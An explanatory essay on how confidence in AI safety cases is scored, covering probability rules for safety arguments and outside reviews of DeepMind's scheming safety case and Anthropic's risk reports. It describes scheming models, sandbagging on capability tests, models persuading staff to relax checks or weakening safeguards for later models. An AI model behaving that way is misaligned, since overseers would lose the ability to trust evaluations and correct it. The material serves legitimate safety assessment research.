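All five fail with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because the estimates were explicitly conditional. Bulldog also pointed out that people can make the opposite error by not multiplying.

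Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but doesn't think that calling the probabilities conditional is enough. Bulldog had recommended taking the outside view on each step, which normally means estimating from how similar cases turned out. Harms objects that this makes little sense deep into a chain of imagined events. For example, nobody can estimate from past cases how often humanity shuts AI down after both ordinary and improved alignment methods fail, because there is no record of such worlds.

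The second and third rows show how much this could matter. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would suggest alignment is harder than Bulldog expected, so better methods should also seem less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% would double the overall risk to 5.2%. Harms also mentions routes to disaster that aren't in the table, such as people using AI to commit atrocities or AI gradually displacing humans. Bulldog had separately given human misuse about 8%.

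Harms then uses Bulldog's own arithmetic against the fourth row. For a shutdown to save humanity, the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quotes Bulldog's earlier remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening.

A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the same reply on another site, objects that if a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, then avoiding it needs only one thing to go right, and the two outcomes can't both be improbable. The logic is correct, but it doesn't refute Harms, whose five conditions are all steps within one of Bulldog's five alternative ways to avoid catastrophe. Multiplying those conditions at 80% each would lower the chance that a shutdown works from 60% to 33%, which would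 raise the overall risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. That is still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, and Harms borrowed the 80% figures to make a point and never defended them.

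## Why can a more thorough safety case get a lower confidence score?

The two simplest rules for scoring a safety case treat each claim as one more thing that could be false, so a company that states everything its argument depends on can score lower than a rival that leaves the same things unsaid. This can happen without any of the biases described so far, even if assessors judge every stated claim correctly.

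### Passing confidence up the argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Assessors first estimate the probability that each of the lowest claims is true, given the evidence directly below it. They combine these estimates into a probability for the claim above, and repeat this until they reach the main claim.

A step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step holds. If a company argues that its system is safe because it has dealt with each hazard on a list, the sideclaim is that the list includes every hazard. Assessors give the sideclaim a probability too.

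Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give two rules for combining the figures. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety cases. The product rule multiplies confidence in the sideclaim W by confidence in the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ:

confidence(C) = confidence(W) × confidence(S₁) × … × confidence(Sₙ).

The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and the rule assumes that doubt about a claim could be as large as all the doubts beneath it added together:

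confidence(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)].

If the right-hand side is negative, assessors treat it as 0.

For two subclaims at 90% and a sideclaim that is certain, the product rule gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. Out of 10,000 possible worlds, each subclaim is false in 1,000. If the subclaims are independent, both are false in 100 worlds, so at least one is false in 1,900. The sum of doubts assumes the worst case, in which the subclaims are never false in the same world, so at least one is false in 2,000. The product rule is exact only if the claims are independent or each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit however the claims depend on each other.

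### Seven days to take a model offline

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The claim is that if an AI system makes a new kind of attack possible, its developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rests on three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its sideclaim | Product |
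|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The company updates its safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Barrett and colleagues made up the 60%, 90% and 80% figures to show how the rules work, although they also tried using language models to produce such estimates. The last column, from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), implies the figures for the sideclaims.

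The confidence score from the evidence alone is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. Including the three sideclaims lowers it to 22%. Barrett and colleagues add a fourth sideclaim, about combining the three parts, and report a score of 0.2. Under the sum of doubts, the evidence contributes 40, 10 and 20 percentage points of doubt, and the three sideclaims add 20, 10 and 30. The total is 130 points, which is more than 100, so the score is 0.

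Barrett and colleagues then worked out what it would take to reach 95% confidence. This small part of the case has seven components: three estimates from evidence and four sideclaims. If all seven are equal, each needs about 99.3% confidence under either rule. They think it would be extremely difficult to reach that level for any of the claims, given how much remains unknown about advanced AI systems.

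A complete safety case is much larger. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93% confidence to meet the target, so each component's chance of being wrong would have to fall from about 1 in 140 to about 1 in 1,400. If all 70 stayed at 99.3%, the product rule would give an overall confidence of 61%, and the sum of doubts would give 51%. The longer case would fall far short of the target even though its components were as strong as those in the short one.

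### Leaving things out

Barrett and colleagues point out that under either rule, adding a claim with any uncertainty always lowers the overall score, so more thorough safety cases will tend to score lower. In their example, if the company deleted the three sideclaims from the table, its score under the product rule would rise from 22% to 43%, even though its monitoring and staff would be the same.

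Bloomfield and Rushby had noticed the problem too. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for their method, they suggested that multiplying "high" confidence across 15 to 25 claims might give only "medium" confidence overall. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledged that cutting any branch off an argument raises confidence in the top claim, which they called counterintuitive.

Assurance 2.0 partly guards against a company raising its score by deleting part of its argument. The assessor must first check that the argument is logically sound, and scores it only if it is. If the company deletes a branch that the argument needs, the remaining claims no longer prove the conclusion, and the assessor should reject the case. This works if the assessor notices the gap. The students and mechanics who studied the pruned fault tree mostly failed to allow for its missing branches. Assessors might similarly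 overlook a hazard that a company left off its list, though nobody has tested this with safety cases.

A shorter argument should also score lower when its steps are larger. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, aviation standards call for both general and detailed requirements for critical software, but only general ones for less critical software. Going straight from the finished program to the general requirements is a bigger step than going through the detailed ones, so it deserves less confidence. If an assessor gave the big step 85% and each of two smaller steps 97%, the longer argument would score 94% and the shorter one 85%. A more thorough argument scores lower only when assessors rate a big step about as highly as a small one.

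Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this manually by multiplying a score by a factor, f, that reflects the extra confidence gained from taking many small, well-justified steps. But the method has no rule for choosing f. In the cyberattack example, an assessor would need to double the score to cancel the effect of the three sideclaims, so f would affect the score about as much as all the sideclaims together. Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce. They suggest limiting the adjustments, using a more explicit process to choose them, or at least requiring a written justification.

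### Counting the doubts that a company has answered

Another way of scoring safety cases has the opposite effect. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes counting defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. If reviewers have raised 40 defeaters and the company has resolved 38, the score is "38 out of 40". Confidence grows as people raise and resolve defeaters, so a company that has resolved 40 can claim more confidence than one that has resolved four.

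The method doesn't define how much confidence grows, and "38 out of 40" is not a probability. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

The effect of a more thorough safety case probably depends on which doubts the assessor had already allowed for. Suppose an assessor gives a claim only 90% because of a vague worry that the tests were too easy. If the company shows that the tests were hard, confidence should rise above 90%. But if the assessor had never thought about the difficulty of the tests, hearing the objection should lower the figure, and a good answer should bring it back to roughly where it started.

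### The same hazards, divided differently

Dozens of researchers have proposed more sophisticated methods for scoring safety cases. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. Six used theories that separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages.

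Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed a detail to see whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could easily blame a strange result on misuse of the technique. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce, and for the third they found the example unsuitable for this kind of test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore go too far when they write that all twelve can give implausible results.

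Three of the nine techniques were sensitive to how the author divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway illustrate this with a technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, which rates how well the evidence supports a claim from 0 to 1. Their imaginary system has 21 hazards. The evidence about hazard 20 scores only 0.05, but the evidence about the other hazards is good, and the overall score is 0.765. When they describe hazards 1 to 19 as one hazard, the score drops to 0.079 and the verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

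In this example, a more detailed list raises the score, whereas under the product rule it would lower it. The hazards are weighted equally, so with 21 of them, each counts for 1/21 of the total and the bad evidence about hazard 20 barely lowers the score. After the merger, the nineteen well-supported hazards count as one, so the bad evidence carries more weight.

However, the drop to 0.079 exaggerates the problem. That figure matches a calculation that keeps the weight of each of the three remaining hazards at 1/21 and counts the unused 18/21 as uncertainty. The table shows the results with other weights.

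| How the author divides the hazards | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards | 1/21 each | 0.765 |
| Three hazards, after merging the first 19 | 1/21 each | 0.079 |
| Three hazards, after merging the first 19 | 1/3 each | 0.555 |
| Three hazards, after merging the first 19 | 19/21 for the merged hazard, 1/21 for each of the others | 0.765 |

With three equal weights that add up to 1, the score still falls a lot, but the argument would probably have remained acceptable. If the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the nineteen it replaced, the score doesn't change. Graydon and Holloway's criticism is still fair, because the papers they reviewed used equal weights in every weighted example about hazards and gave no other advice on choosing weights.

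Averaging can also let good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about another. The overall score was 0.801 when the evidence about hazard 20 was as good as the rest, and ruining that evidence lowered the score by less than 0.04. A company could exploit this by splitting the hazards it had handled well into many small ones.

One of the Bayesian techniques had a different weakness, in that its score barely fell when a company's list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. In the technique's example, the case for safety is that the company has eliminated every hazard on the list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

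Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown any of these techniques to be reliable enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They proposed some tests for a good technique. Different people scoring the same argument should get similar results, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Two acceptable arguments about the same system should also get similar scores, even if they are organised differently. The product rule would often fail that last test when one argument is much more detailed than the other.

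### Four ways for subclaims to support a claim

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They say that both give very low scores for the top claim and take little account of the argument. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. They start by imagining every scenario in which the claim would be false, then ask how much of the total concern about those scenarios each subclaim removes.

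Some subclaims are diverse, meaning that they support the same claim in different ways. For instance, a company might use both testing and automated code analysis to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault activated it. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and the analysis would miss 10% of whatever testing missed, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Adding the analysis therefore raises confidence from 95% to 99.5%, whereas the old product rule would have lowered it to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

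Other subclaims are partitioned, with each covering a separate part of the concern. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards that can occur alone or together:

| Situation | Share of the risk | Confidence that the system handles it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Everything else, including both together | 10% | 80% | 8% |
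| Total | 100% | | 90.5% |

If the assessor is 99% confident that these three situations cover everything without overlapping, the final score is 89.6%.

A subclaim can also be contained in another, meaning it removes only concerns that the other already removes. The combined score is then the higher of the two. If the code analysis could catch only problems that testing had already caught, confidence would stay at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this calculation, except as a cautious estimate when an assessor can't show that two subclaims are independent.

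Finally, subclaims are cumulative when each builds on the ones before it and all of them are necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby classify the three subclaims about taking an AI system offline this way. The company can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected, and the later estimates are for cases where the earlier steps worked. The old product rule is exactly right here, so their new method still gives 22%. The monitoring plan from earlier sections has the same structure, so its 66% wouldn't change either.

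The new method therefore makes a more thorough safety case look better when the extra detail describes another source of evidence or divides the risk into separate parts, but not when the detail reveals another step that has to work.

### Splitting a claim in two

A properly weighted average doesn't change when someone divides the risk more finely. Suppose the author splits "hazard 1 alone" into daytime and night-time cases, each with 30% of the risk and 90% confidence. Each contributes 27 points, or 54 together, so the total is still 90.5%. The total also stays the same if the assessor decides that the system handles 97% of daytime cases but only 83% of night-time ones, because those two figures average 90%.

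An assessor might be 90% confident in a single claim. If the safety case splits that claim into two that must both be true, and the assessor gives each one 90%, the product rule lowers the combined confidence to 81%, as with the divided step in the monitoring plan.

Weighted averages lose their advantage if the assessor gives every part equal weight. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example based on Graydon and Holloway's criticism, in which two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the 95% subclaim with ten smaller subclaims, all at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

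Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived. They argue that a risk usually divides naturally into parts, and that confidence in the parts would change if someone divided it differently. For example, a tenth of a set of tests provides weaker evidence than the whole set. That is true of tests, but it doesn't apply to Graydon and Holloway's 21 hazards, because each had its own evidence and the merger changed none of it. A better reply is that the ten new subclaims should share the weight of the one they replaced. Each would then count for 5%, and the average would stay at 72.5%.

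### When the evidence shares a blind spot

The new method gives its highest scores to diverse evidence, but only if the sources fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that independence matters most when confidence is low. Two sources with 49% confidence each give a combined 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

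Whether two sources are independent matters more for the remaining risk when confidence is high. The table compares how much doubt remains when the sources are independent and when one adds nothing to the other.

| Confidence in each source | Doubt if independent | Doubt if one adds nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 49% | 26% | 51% | 2 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

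An assessor who wrongly treats two excellent sources as independent could therefore underestimate the doubt by a factor of 100. The five cooling systems at Browns Ferry, for example, looked independent but weren't.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Two teams might both report that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, but if they used the same test questions, a flaw in those questions would mislead both. Herd, Kelly and colleagues say that the independence assumption often fails in practice, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model (*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, 2026).

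Bloomfield and Rushby include a sideclaim to deal with this, but the way they use it can make a case look worse when evidence is added. If an assessor is only 90% sure that testing and code analysis are diverse enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 90%, which is lower than the 95% for testing alone. Multiplying by the sideclaim assumes that the whole argument is worthless if the two sources aren't diverse. But the company would still have its tests, and if the 95% for testing remains valid, confidence should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

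### The assessor chooses the answer

Even if every estimate is fair, the assessor still has to decide how the subclaims support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much this decision matters by applying different calculations to three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the assessor treats the subclaims | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Independent and all necessary (product rule) | 61.2% |
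| Cumulative, with later subclaims at 89% and 95% given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse | 99.7% |

The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a 150-fold difference. In a real case, the structure of the argument should rule out most of these options. For example, three steps in an emergency procedure clearly aren't three independent sources of evidence. But a company seeking approval has a reason to describe its evidence as diverse, and a critic has a reason to call every subclaim necessary.

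The choice between partitioned and necessary subclaims is especially easy to get wrong. In the example with two hazards, 90.5% is the chance that the system handles a dangerous situation, if the three kinds of situation arise in the stated proportions. If the assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% sure that the system can handle each kind, and these judgements are independent, the chance that it can handle all three is only 68%. A regulator who asks whether an AI system is safe from outside hackers, dishonest employees and its own misbehaviour probably wants the second figure, but a company could report the first, which is much higher.

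Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several calculations when it's unclear how the subclaims depend on each other, and investigating further if the answers differ a lot. They still find the old rules useful as an extra check, because a low product can draw attention to a weak subclaim that an average would hide.

A Bayesian network can give a more thorough safety case a higher score because it includes what an extra check does, instead of treating the check as one more claim that might be false. In one example with invented numbers, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. Adding a check on whether the program's specification is easy to test lowers that chance to 13%, and confidence in a program that passes its tests rises from 99.49% to 99.85%.

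The drawback is the amount of information required. One Bayesian technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed needs nine input probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for each step, and an argument may have thousands of steps. Herd and colleagues propose a different system that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, but a longer chain of reasoning can lower its scores too. In their example, the assessors have complete belief in the evidence and 95% belief in each step of reasoning, but the resulting belief in the main claim is only 86%.

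### From a confidence score to a risk

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. In their 2024 paper, they add that the absolute numbers mean little, and that the calculations are mainly useful for comparing arguments about the same system or finding the weak parts of one argument. Requiring every AI company to score at least 95% would go against this advice and reward companies for writing shorter safety cases.

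A regulator who needs an estimate of risk also has to consider what happens if the argument is wrong. The 2025 report gives a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't.

In the cyberattack example, P was 43% without the three sideclaims and 22% with them. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 1% if the company can take its system offline within a week, and 10% if it can't. The overall risk is then 6.1% without the sideclaims and 8.0% with them. Writing down the sideclaims halves the confidence score but raises the estimated risk by only about a third. If the system were too weak to help attackers much, a slow response would make little difference, and the estimated risk would hardly change.

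## What did outside reviewers find when they took published AI safety arguments apart?

Reviewers who went through AI safety arguments claim by claim found undefined terms, thin evidence and routes to harm that the developers had left out. These faults lowered their confidence in the arguments, but one group of reviewers still agreed with the developer that the risk was low.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini couldn't scheme

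In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable of causing severe harm in this way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

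DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, to get past the people overseeing it. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of both.

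Under this structure, DeepMind's argument holds if either set of tests is right. If the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have an independent 10% chance of having missed a dangerous ability, the chance that both did is only 1%. But the reviewers argue that either ability could be dangerous on its own. People might tell a model that lacks awareness what it needs to know, and a model that can't hide its actions could still persuade employees to relax their checks. The argument then fails if either set of tests missed something, and the chance of that is 19%. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.

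Even the 1% could be too low, because a model might deliberately do badly on tests. This is called sandbagging, and it would make both sets of results unreliable at once.

### What the six reviewers found

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Everyone first read the safety case alone and noted their doubts. The team then checked each claim and each step between claims, drew up their own model of the system, listed routes to severe harm and assessed the test results. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

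| DeepMind's claim | Evidence DeepMind offered | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, with two sources | One of the sources also describes failures that need no situational awareness |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Threat modelling and examples showing that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm | No threat modelling or examples, only a short comparison with human employees |
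| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that much stealth | Five tests | Two tests gave useful support, and two others slightly favoured the opposite conclusion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness | 11 tests | Nine of the tests measured the same thing |

The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant the model for its own staff or for all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run products with billions of users. A reader could easily accept the one-sentence claim without noticing these gaps, because everybody has some idea of what severe harm is.

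The safety case also lacked sideclaims. DeepMind considered three threats, in which a scheming model sabotages code, research or human decisions, but didn't argue that this list was complete. It also attached test results to claims without explaining why the results supported them. Leaving out these assumptions was one of the safety case's main faults, even though writing them down would have lowered its score under the product rule described earlier.

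### Harm without scheming

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised their own routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's. In some, a misaligned model gradually weakens the safeguards that a later model will face. In others, the harm is accidental. Staff might come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand its work, or an employee might give a model far more access than it needs. These accidents require neither stealth nor situational awareness, so they could happen even if all of DeepMind's test results were right.

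DeepMind could answer much of this criticism by narrowing its claim, as the reviewers recommend. Most of the argument's text is about harm from scheming, not accidents. Accidents count against the argument only because its main claim, read literally, covers any severe harm from a misaligned model.

A more serious problem is the premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind used it to infer that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to be good at hiding things. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes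 and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike clearly qualifies. Both cases were also accidents, and someone defending DeepMind could reply that a scheming model has to cause harm deliberately, without anyone noticing until it's too late. The reviewers answer that a single bad change can be enough if ordinary checks let it through, and CrowdStrike supports that. They also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid enormous unauthorised bets. That case is closer to scheming, although one could equally cite it as an example of exceptional stealth.

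### Eleven tests that amounted to three

Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two each checked something different, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests.

If each distinct test had an even chance of missing a model's situational awareness, eleven independent tests would all miss it one time in 2,048, but three would all miss it one time in eight. A reader who knew only that there were eleven tests, and not how many were distinct, could therefore be far too confident in the results.

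The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly at tasks like the ones tested. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that the model would also lack these abilities in real use. In real use, it might have tools, a memory and information from earlier sessions, which most of the tests didn't include.

### What the team noticed on a first reading

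Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues don't list which faults the team found only after dividing the argument. They do report that the team's combined notes from the first reading already included doubts about many of the faults. People with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. The team had studied the review method the week before, so even the first reading wasn't naive.

The team could hardly have learned that nine tests measured the same thing, or that a cited source also described failures without situational awareness, without going through the tests and sources one at a time. But dividing the argument also made them lose track of four significant doubts from the first reading. At the end, they found that nobody had followed these up. One was that DeepMind had considered whether the model was able to scheme, but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that DeepMind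 treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly capable of it.

The team marks 10 of the 20 defeaters on its final list as doubts that DeepMind had already raised about its own argument. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that AI can act faster than people can check, and that it had compared the model with very few humans. The reviewers object that, for these 10, DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. A reader who took all 20 as new discoveries would lose more confidence in the safety case than the review justifies.

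The reviewers showed that DeepMind's argument was weaker than it looked, but they didn't try to show that severe harm would happen. They also didn't calculate a confidence score, because they thought one would mean little until DeepMind had fixed the argument. We can't tell from their review how much higher they would have put the risk.

### Agreeing with Anthropic for different reasons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models, and has estimated the risk as well as criticising the argument. The first was a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) obtained extra evidence for that review, and both organisations revised their documents several times as a result.

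Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. A May 2026 review (METR, 2026) found that the survey had too few participants, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The review also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

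Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But METR agreed that the risk was very low because it had since tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR still found the argument inadequate in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In terms of the formula at the end of the previous section, METR had little confidence in the argument but thought the risk was very low whether or not the argument was right.

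Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has about 60 pages on this risk and divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, which resembles DeepMind's argument. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, a kind of sideclaim that DeepMind left out.

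Dividing the argument makes some of its assumptions easier to see. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this with four subclaims, but rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The combined claim can be stronger than its parts, but only if no single flaw undermines all four.

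Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

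If they are right, the risk may not stay low as models become more capable, even if alignment and safeguards remain as good as they are now. DeepMind's safety case has the same weakness. It relies on models lacking situational awareness and planning ability, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that developers are trying to improve both because they make a model more useful.

METR's October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but didn't change any of their conclusions.

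### What the public didn't see

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public report would have tended to judge that part of the argument too favourably. METR still thought the overall risk was low.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

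Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR also reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers at the two organisations, who had seen it, were very unsure what it showed overall.

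### How practitioners check safety cases

People who review safety cases in other industries also tend to give their verdicts in words. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Their most common methods were peer review, raising and answering defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They said extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about the methods' trustworthiness made confidence harder to assess. Diemert and colleagues looked for people from a range of industries but recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the 19 may not be typical.

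In the DeepMind review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have since tried all three of the common methods on an AI safety case. Two members of the team also tried a more formal approach, asking how much more likely each test result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found that this made them think harder about the evidence, but that the output wasn't directly useful. The team didn't report numbers because the numbers would have been highly subjective, and because the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities. They recommend that reviewers assess the evidence individually before discussing it, so that the developer and their colleagues have less influence on what they notice.

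### Were the reviewers looking for faults?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say they set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter developers' bias towards their own arguments. It's a good way to find mistakes, but it mostly produces reasons for doubt. The observers in the study of student assignments also raised problems far more often than the students did, despite having very little to read. Some of the doubt in the DeepMind review probably came from the reviewers' task rather than from the amount of detail.

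The reviewers also held the safety case to a demanding standard. They judged it as the basis for a decision to deploy the model, even though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it only as research. For systems that could cause severe harm, they say, safety engineers typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, far more evidence than any published AI safety case could provide.

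METR also looked for faults and found many, but it still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Reviewers evidently don't always conclude that a model is dangerous. Some people worry that METR is too lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough and quotes its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A reviewer's position could therefore raise or lower its estimate of the risk.

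We should also be careful about comparing companies by the number of faults reviewers have found. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. DeepMind came closer than most, and its reviewers praised it for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses. If it had published a single reassuring paragraph instead, reviewers would have had far fewer tests and sources to criticise, but the model would have been no safer.

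Researchers could run an experiment to separate the effect of detail from the effect of the reviewer's role. They would give some people a one-page summary of a safety case and others the full argument, ask half of each group to attack it and half to defend it, and have everyone estimate the risk. If the full argument raised the estimates of both attackers and defenders, the detail would be the likelier explanation.

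## How do proponents and critics choose how much detail to give or demand?

People who argue about AI safety plans usually demand detail about the parts they doubt and accept general statements about the parts they believe. That could be bias, but it can also be a sensible way to find where two people disagree. Readers can check what people wrote but mostly have to guess why they gave or demanded detail.

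### OpenAI's plan to have AI do the research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes a three-part plan: train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate work that is too hard to check unaided, and finally train models to do alignment research. The last part was the goal because OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and it hoped to build an AI system that could look for one faster and better than people can.

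OpenAI defended this last part in general terms. It expected more alignment problems to appear, some of them "entirely new", so it couldn't list the solutions in advance. It argued that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that an AI research assistant would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. In the discussion under *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, one commenter asked why OpenAI thought it could make significant progress. Another found the approach plausible because the company was running experiments on real systems that kept getting better.

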